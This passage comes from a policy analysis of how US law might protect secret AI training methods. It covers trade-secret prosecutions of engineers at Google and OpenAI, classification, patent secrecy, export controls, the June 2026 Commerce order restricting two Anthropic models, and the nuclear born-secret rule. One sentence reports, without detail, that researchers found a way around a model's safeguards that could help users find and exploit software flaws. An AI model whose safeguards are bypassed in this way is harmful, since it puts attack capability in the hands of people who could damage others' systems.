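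Chhabria's main reason was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from months later. In the indictment, every dated item offered as proof of this intention is from November or December 2023: a presentation that cited national AI policy, an application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling to government agencies. Prosecutors argued that he had planned this from the beginning and was continuing the same crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. At a hearing in June, Chhabria pointed out that they had never told the jury that the download was a theft. In the order, which Mint quotes, he wrote that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding "knew or intended" during the earlier period to benefit the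 Chinese government.

Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the order called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and Adams and Brown (2026) write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that ineptitude, as well as timing, can undermine proof of a plan to help a foreign state. The decision does not make § 1831 unusable. Prosecutors might have won if they had had a message from 2022 about a state customer, or if they had presented the December download as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer said the government "could have cured it with a few sentences".

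Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria, who now called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and just over $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, and Google still had its files and had no obvious lost sales. The low range suggests that prosecutors did not establish a large loss.

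The missing day may matter to Ding, who is a permanent resident, because immigration law treats a theft with a sentence of a year or more as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation much harder to avoid. His lawyers said he already faced possible deportation.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without persuading a jury. The effect is probably small, since Ding's lawyers had told the court that Zhisuan was defunct. Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors could also appeal the acquittal, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is high.

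### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan concerns conversations, which is closer to how a training method might leak. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Agents arrested him on 9 October. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say that he used an AI chatbot to help build the device, encrypted its memory card and may have planned to hide others. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg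 report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers told the court that his wife had to leave the United States by that date under immigration rules and that he was about to start parental leave.

In November prosecutors said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings from September and at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The defence describes him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse motive. Its request for his release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*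 (2026), a summary of a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was incomplete, and EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that they consider some of the recorded information possible trade secrets.

In late November Alfozan still faced only one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. To convict him, prosecutors must show that he deliberately recorded, or tried to record, private conversations that he was not part of. They don't have to prove what the conversations were worth, how well OpenAI guarded them or whom he wanted to help. The interception charge is therefore safer than theft of trade secrets while investigators are going through the recordings, though its maximum sentence is half that for trade secret theft.

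OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A training method could still have been taken if someone described it aloud in the conference room. Prosecutors say executives often discussed unpublished research there, but they have not publicly identified any method on the recordings.

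A magistrate judge who had refused bail in October released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November, with an electronic tag and a curfew. The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial should begin on 20 January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

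### Suits over departing staff

Companies can also sue, and they need only show that a theft more likely than not occurred. In the best-known suit, Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017. It alleged that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Uber settled during the trial in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence even though the case had no foreign link. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

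The recent suits between AI laboratories have produced less. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, claiming that he had copied confidential files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI itself. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint because it described the actions of former xAI employees but no wrongdoing by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new one. According to Mint, Apple and OpenAI have also been in litigation over claims that recruits took confidential files to their new jobs.

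These disputes are mostly about copied files. A judge can order someone to return a document or stay off a project, but a researcher who has learned a method will still know it. A suit is also little use against a company in China with no assets within an American court's reach. Suits may still help protect methods indirectly, by making laboratories more careful about what new recruits bring with them.

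### What prosecutors must prove when the information is classified

To convict a leaker under the Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. § 793), prosecutors must show that the information related to national defence, that the government kept it closely held, and that the defendant wilfully gave it to someone with no right to it or kept it without permission. If the information was not in a document or other object, they must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. A classification marking is strong evidence, but not proof, that information relates to national defence. Prosecutors do not have to prove commercial value, harm to a company or a plan to benefit a particular government. Under a lesser offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1924, staff who knowingly remove classified documents and intend to keep them somewhere unauthorised face up to five years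 in prison.

If the government had been able to classify Google's files and Ding had held a clearance, uploading the first one to his personal account would probably have been a crime. Prosecutors would not have needed to show what he hoped to do in China, the point on which the espionage counts failed. He might also have received a much longer sentence. Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked military secrets, got 15 years in 2024, although some of them concerned a war then in progress.

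Classification would help prosecutors much less with a method that a researcher remembers. A cleared researcher is allowed to know the method, so prosecutors would still need a witness or recording to prove that he told someone, as they would in a trade secret case. They would not have to argue about the method's commercial value or whether its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Prosecutors would also have to discuss the method in court. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary in place of classified evidence, but if no summary is fair to the defendant, the government may have to choose between disclosing the secret and dropping the charge. Judges in trade secret cases can also keep details from the public. But if a method can be explained in two sentences, even a summary could reveal it.

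If an insider works for a foreign state, prosecutors may not need to show that the information was classified or a trade secret. Under 18 U.S.C. § 951, it is a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who passed users' personal information to Saudi Arabia, received 42 months for this and related offences, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. That is more than three times Ding's sentence, for information that was neither. But prosecutors had evidence that Abouammo was paid and directed from abroad, which they did not have for Ding.

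### Weak deterrence or poor detection

Supporters of classification can point out that Ding copied secrets for a year, tried to build a company on them and received less than a year in prison. An engineer who got away with it could earn far more than he stood to lose. Some suspects never come to trial. Weibao Wang, an Apple engineer accused of taking source code for self-driving cars, flew to China in 2018 on the night agents searched his home, and prosecutors did not announce charges until 2023. His case was one of the first from a federal strike force on technology theft. *Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023), a note by the law firm Orrick, cited it as evidence that economic espionage is difficult to charge.

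The opposing view is that trade secret law is adequate and the difficulty is catching people. Once Google noticed Ding, the jury convicted him of every theft and the judge upheld those verdicts. His lawyers say his career in technology is over. But Google took 19 months to notice, and found most of the files only because he had appeared at a conference. At OpenAI, security staff found the recorder in a routine check, after it had allegedly captured dozens of meetings. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a think-tank report on Chinese economic espionage, describes insiders as the most damaging route. Classifying Google's files would not by itself have alerted anyone that an insider was copying them.

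Nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed, but suppose a thief has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and would then serve 12 months. The expected penalty is 1.2 months. A six-year sentence, about what prosecutors wanted for Ding, would raise that to 7.2 months, and so would a 60% chance of getting caught with the sentence unchanged. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so better monitoring would probably deter more theft than the same proportional increase in punishment.

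Classification would bring some monitoring, since cleared staff accept searches and work on separate networks. Ding's method of copying material through the Notes application would have failed on a laptop with no internet connection. But a company can bar internet access on its own, and security also fails in classified workplaces. Teixeira's superiors caught him taking notes on intelligence months before his arrest but let him keep his access.

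For copied files, the evidence fits poor detection better than weak law. For methods that people pass on in conversation, the evidence is too thin to tell, because none of these prosecutions rests on a stolen training recipe. Such thefts may be rare, or companies may seldom discover them and prosecutors may be unable to prove them. A harsher law would help prosecutors with these cases only if it also made the thefts easier to prove.

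Congress could make proof easier without classifying anything, for example by extending § 1831 to thefts meant to benefit companies based in certain countries, whether or not the state controls them. Prosecutors could then have charged Ding on the evidence of his dealings with Rongshu in 2022, when he was still copying files. But an engineer who took a secret to an ordinary private employer would be guilty of economic espionage because of where the company was based, and the government's record with the China Initiative is a reason for caution.

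## Powers the US government already has over privately developed methods

Criminal law mostly punishes theft after it has happened. To make a training method secret before any theft, officials need legal power over information that a private company created and owns. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to business judgement. How much the government could do under existing law depends on which power it uses.

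The same example can test each of these powers. Suppose a private laboratory, spending only its own money, finds a method that cuts the cost of a training run to a third. The laboratory keeps the method secret. At the average pace from 2012 to 2023, the whole field took nearly 13 months to achieve such a gain, so officials would have good reason to care who learned the method.

### Classification

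A privately developed training method would pass most of the tests for classification under Executive Order 13526. Science and technology relating to national security is one of the eight subjects that officials may classify, and an official could easily describe the damage if a Chinese company obtained the method. But the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government, and the method fails that test. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so a general power to regulate AI companies would probably not be enough.

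The White House order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. This would give the laboratory little protection, since a recipe that cuts the cost of a frontier model by two-thirds is closer to engineering than to basic research. The rule might protect a theoretical result about why large models learn as they do. Officials must also leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt the need to classify it, but nobody can enforce that requirement in court.

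President Carter's 1978 order protected private research more explicitly than the 2009 order does. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes a paragraph that barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the developer had drawn on classified information. The 2009 order omits that paragraph from its limits, so private research now depends on the general condition about ownership and control for protection.

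The 2009 order was apparently still in force in September 2026. That month, Lauren Harper complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that presidents run the classification system almost entirely by executive order, with nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act as the main exception. A president could therefore remove the ownership condition without asking Congress.

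Even if an executive order let an official classify a laboratory's method as Secret, the classification might not bind the people who know the method, because executive orders instruct government agencies. The laboratory's researchers have never signed a secrecy agreement with the government, and they did not get the method from it. Prosecutors could try the Espionage Act, but they would have to show that the government had closely held the information, which would be hard if the government never had it.

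A contract can change the answer:

| The laboratory's situation | Could officials classify the method? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It has no government money or contract | No | The government neither owns nor controls the method, and nobody produced it for the government |
| It sells finished models to the Pentagon | Probably not | The method came from the laboratory's own research, although officials could classify how the Pentagon uses the models |
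| A government contract pays for the research | Yes | The laboratory produced the method for the government |
| It spends its own money, but its staff draw on classified information | Yes, at least in part | The method could reveal information that is already classified |
| The government buys the method or runs the project | Yes | The government owns the method or controls access to it |

These answers follow from the order's wording, but a real contract could complicate them by dividing the rights in a method between the company and the government. A laboratory with a research contract could not simply wait for an official to notice its method, because a contractor or grantee that produces something that may need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

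Classification under a contract can also extend to the company's products. In the 1960s the Michigan company Conductron made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force classified the tiles, apparently because anyone who analysed one could have learned how well it absorbed radar. By June 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, and it told the Air Force the material would be ideal for some commercial uses. Disposing of the waste tiles would have cost the Air Force around $650,000, and that September it declassified them instead.

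A laboratory that developed the threefold method under a defence contract could have a similar problem. Because weights can reveal training methods, officials might want to restrict every model the laboratory trained with the method, including the ones it sells to the public.

The government can also require better security as a condition of buying a company's models, but it is unsettled how hard it may push a company that refuses. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump banned its products across the government. In August Judge Rita Lin found that these measures were unlawful retaliation, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful,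 judge rules*. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, holding that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases concerned how the government could use the company's models, but a laboratory that refused to protect its methods to an official standard could face similar pressure.

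### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that belong entirely to private people, but only if they apply for a patent. The Patent Office sends applications that might interest the military to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

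An agency can meet the test for a secrecy order more easily than the test for classification, because it doesn't have to describe any damage. The House committee found that neither the Patent Office nor any higher authority could challenge the agency's opinion, and that the defence agencies had delegated the decision to officials far down the ranks. By 1980 no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The number of orders in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years.

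Inventors have a right to compensation, but the committee called it "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and had denied ten of the claims. Defence agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy the invention.

The laboratory in the example can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. A patent would be a poor way to protect its method anyway, because the laboratory would have to describe the method in full and could rarely tell whether rivals were using it in their own data centres. A Navy lawyer made a related point in 1950 about a paint that kept ships' hulls clean for 18 months. He said he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application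 would reveal "the complete story". A company that sells access to a model but keeps the training recipe to itself is in roughly the same position as the Navy was.

The Act therefore mainly affects inventors who are willing to disclose their work. Congress could extend it to trade secrets, but under the Act the government learns of inventions from patent applications, and nobody files one for a trade secret. An extended law would need to make companies report their methods.

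### Export controls on know-how

Export controls come closest to covering a laboratory's training method, because they apply regardless of who owns the information or whether anyone has sought a patent. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines "technology" as information, written down or not, that is necessary for developing, producing or using a product, software or other technology. A training method is information for developing software, so it fits this definition fairly well.

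If exporting the method required a licence, explaining it to a foreign engineer in the laboratory's own office would be a deemed export to the country where the engineer most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Iran who had since become a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

Most commercial know-how does not need an export licence for most destinations. To restrict a training method, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would normally have to add it, or a category that includes it, to the list of controlled items. BIS could also privately notify a company that it needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

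The Bureau of Industry and Security's export controls exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A training method that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons qualifies for neither exemption. But the company could probably remove the method from the controls by publishing it. To prevent this, the government would need to forbid publication, which raises a First Amendment problem.

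The closest BIS has come to a general rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It added the weights of some of the most advanced models to the control list, namely models trained with more than 10^26 calculations whose weights were not public. It did not list training methods. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

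### The order of June 2026

Thirteen months later the same administration restricted two AI models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restrictions in a letter to the company on 12 June 2026. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some safeguards removed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

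Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The restrictions applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

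The apparent trigger was a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the problem was narrow, other companies' models had it too, and it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. Its older models stayed available.

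On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued in federal court to strike down the order (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

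Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for the models. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without a public order.

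On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The department reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Legion then dropped its suit (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

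### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that its goods will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

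Lawyers had several doubts about whether these powers covered what he did, the most serious of which concerned remote access. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but not its weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

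An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a deemed export, which requires the company to "release" technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to something does not by itself reveal the technology inside it. The government could reply that distillation lets foreign companies extract some of the technology through access alone. But the rules do not treat giving a foreign person in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from the program, and it is hard to see why distillation should be different.

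It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology." The department had previously tried to control weights, and Lutnick did not identify any product or software whose development required the two models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that an individual answer might count as technology if it contained the information someone needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick had not made that argument, and his letter restricted the models as a whole.

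The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) makes the same point about "is informed" letters, which Commerce has regularly used to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

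The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they said the 2018 Act required before the department controlled an emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that "is informed" letters did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He may be right about "is informed" letters, which the regulation authorises, but his answer is less convincing about the emerging technology section, which Lutnick also cited.

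These doubts are strong, particularly the one about access, but a court might have had little chance to act on them. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on court review of agency actions. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers altogether or violated the Constitution, and Legion made arguments of both kinds.

Other agencies would have had legal problems too. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, which would help control access, but Congress has barred the president from using those powers to restrict "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that no single set of powers clearly supports what Lutnick did.

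### What would change if the order concerned a method

If Lutnick had written to the laboratory and ordered it not to share its threefold method with foreign staff without a licence, he would have had a stronger legal case that an export was involved, which was the weakest point of the June order. A foreign engineer who reads the method's code, or hears a colleague explain it, learns the technology itself, and the department has treated such conversations as deemed exports for decades. Several people who doubted that using Fable 5 was an export would probably accept that explaining how Anthropic trained it could be one.

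The military intelligence regulation would fit a training method less well. Officials could at least argue that a foreign intelligence service would use Mythos 5 to break into computers, but a method that makes training cheaper is several steps from any particular military use and would help a company that trains a translation tool just as much. The department could more easily call the method an emerging technology, but that section of the Act comes with the consultation and notice requirements that the members of Congress asked about. A public notice describing the method precisely enough for companies to comply might also reveal much of it.

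Officials would also have to know that the method existed. Anthropic had announced its models, but a laboratory has no duty to tell the government about an unpublished training method. The America First Policy Institute found a similar gap for models, because Lutnick's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not their successors. It cited reports that Anthropic had finished training a newer model in late June, which foreign staff could presumably have used. A method would be even harder to specify in an order, since a laboratory may change it every few weeks and officials would have to decide when it had become a different one.

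An order on a training method would be difficult to comply with in a different way from the June order, which Anthropic could obey within hours by switching off two models. A laboratory cannot make its staff forget a method, so the order would apply only to what they learned afterwards. If 200 people know the method, the laboratory would need to identify the foreign nationals who are not permanent residents or refugees, close the method's code and meetings to them, and apply for a licence for each one it wanted to keep on the project. If it could not separate them quickly, it could stop using the method, but a training run that had cost $100 million would then cost $300 million.

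Such an order would not make the method secret as classification does, because citizens and permanent residents could still learn it without vetting. But if someone took the method abroad, prosecutors could bring an export charge without having to prove that it was a trade secret or that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government. If Google's files had needed a licence for China, for example, prosecutors could have charged anyone who knowingly sent them there without one, whatever their purpose.

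The June episode also suggests that an order can work without a sound legal basis. Lutnick's letter changed a major company's behaviour within a day, and two weeks later he reported that the company had made commitments to the government. A laboratory that received a letter about its training methods would have a strong incentive to offer better security instead of fighting for months in court. But much of the pressure on the government in June came from customers who had lost a service and from politicians who had read about it. If BIS privately told a laboratory to keep foreign researchers away from a method, customers would not notice. The laboratory might not want to reveal that it had a method worth restricting, so the order could last much longer than 18 days.

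### What the president and Congress have said about protecting laboratories

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the source of the voluntary framework for frontier models. The order, as reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), aims to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property". That aim is broad enough to include training methods, but it is a statement of policy and gives officials no new power.

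The framework concerns finished or nearly finished models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model to other trusted partners, and agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* (2026) reports that a draft Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, while companies had wanted 14. The order requires suitable confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protection for what the companies share. These terms set no standard for how a laboratory protects the secrets it keeps.

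The order also states that its section on the framework does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two models. This is consistent with the order's text, which limits only what that section authorises and leaves the department's existing export powers alone. In practice, those powers now support the voluntary scheme. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that stayed outside the framework, so a developer might reasonably regard the framework as less voluntary than its text suggests.

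For the laboratory in the example, taking part would not make its method a government secret. Officials could classify their own test results, but the method would still belong to the laboratory. If the laboratory also gave the government an explanation of how it had trained the model, lawyers could disagree over whether officials now had enough control over that information to classify it. A cautious laboratory would settle that point in the agreement before sharing anything beyond the model.

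National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, comes closer to addressing the concerns of people who want to protect methods. It replaces a Biden administration directive and instructs agencies to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". Agencies had until 3 October to form partnerships with companies. The memorandum imposes no duties on companies and leaves in place the state employment laws that hamper vetting.

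Congress has mostly used its power over purchasing. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, tells the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and insider threats, and to write them into its contracts. This could improve security at laboratories that want defence work, but it does not bind those without defence contracts. How far the standards protect training methods will depend on how the Pentagon drafts them.

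The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes new bans on certain suppliers and new frameworks for supply-chain risk, which concern what the Pentagon buys.

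A separate intelligence bill, which a House committee approved in July, would expand the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, give it a firmer legal basis, and improve how government agencies share information about AI threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). It would also deny intelligence funding to national laboratories that do not restrict access by foreign nationals from certain countries. That condition would apply to government-funded laboratories such as Los Alamos, not to a private company like the one in the example.

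## How the born-secret rule has worked for nuclear information

The government's general powers over private know-how only partly cover a company's own discoveries, but under the Atomic Energy Act even private nuclear discoveries are born secret. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 Act and the 1954 Act that replaced it are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Officials have applied the rule over the past 80 years, including to private companies and a magazine.

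### From voluntary silence to a statute

Physicists started nuclear secrecy before the government took an interest in it. In early 1939, weeks after German chemists split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing American papers on fission and holding back the sensitive ones. The Army later applied much tighter secrecy rules to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

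After the war, many of the scientists wanted the government to lift its controls on basic research. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". His committee could not find a workable line between the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada pushed the senators towards tighter control. The secretary of war warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from sharing militarily valuable information that private individuals had discovered.

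The committee replaced the distinction with a new category, Restricted Data. The 1946 Act defined it as "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (such as the uranium or plutonium in a bomb), or the use of that material to produce power. The 1954 Act added the design of weapons and changed some terms, but kept the same structure. Both Acts excluded any data that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, had chosen to release.

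Under ordinary classification, information that no official has reviewed stays public, but information on these three subjects stays secret. A physicist who, working at home, finds a better way to enrich uranium has created Restricted Data even if no official knows about it. Under the Act, she may have the idea but may not share it with anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that, without a security clearance, she might not even be allowed to keep her own notes. The rule is this strict because a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave unprotected while officials decide whether to classify it.

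The Act contains neither the phrase "born secret" nor any statement that it covers private research. In 1947 the attorney general told the commission that Congress had probably meant to include private work, but he admitted that applying the Act to it was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested adding a few words to remove the doubt. The commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

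### Penalties, injunctions and release

The 1954 Act originally allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help another country. An authorised person who knowingly disclosed such data to an unauthorised one without that intent faced a $2,500 fine. The long prison sentences therefore depend on what the defendant intended or had reason to believe, as they do under the Espionage Act.

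The attorney general can also ask a federal court for an injunction against a person who "is about to" break the law. An injunction against publishing something is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance. American courts have long regarded prior restraints as the most suspect kind of limit on speech.

The commission released information mainly by subject. In August 1948, for example, it opened mathematics, instruments, and most physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Later discoveries in an open subject were not secret. Information on uranium, plutonium and reactors stayed secret, although industry wanted to build nuclear power stations. The 1946 Act let the commission release only what could be published "without adversely affecting" national defence. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which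 gave officials more room for judgement, and required them to keep reviewing what was still secret.

The commission released far more after that, but its critics still thought it was wrong to make information secret by default. In 1957 a patent lawyer, Theodore Kenyon, told Congress that outsiders could not be sure what the commission had released, so they dared to publish only what they knew was out of date. An engineering professor, V. Lawrence Parsegian, complained that only a favoured few knew the state of reactor technology, so only they could have new ideas about it. An expert panel had already advised Congress to limit the rule to weapons. The commission answered that secrecy had not held back civilian nuclear power. Neither side could easily prove its point, because there was no way to measure how many ideas secrecy had prevented.

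Officials later decided that they had released too much. Most lawyers thought the commission could not make information secret again after declassifying it. This became a problem when India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and concern grew that published American data was helping other countries develop a bomb. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's secrecy powers, some control over sensitive information that was no longer classified.

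Regulations from 1998 went further by letting the department classify new information in a subject it had already declassified, unless the information was widely known. They also gave private researchers more protection, because only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can now classify privately produced information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. This brings private work closer to ordinary classification, in which an official has to decide. The requirement was first used in June 2001 for SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Quist doubts that the Act allows some of the discretion that other parts of the regulations assume.

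### Private centrifuges and laser fusion

During the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission avoided deciding whether the born-secret rule covered information that companies developed privately. Companies received nuclear information only through contracts or permits that bound them to the commission's security rules, so it already controlled whatever they discovered.

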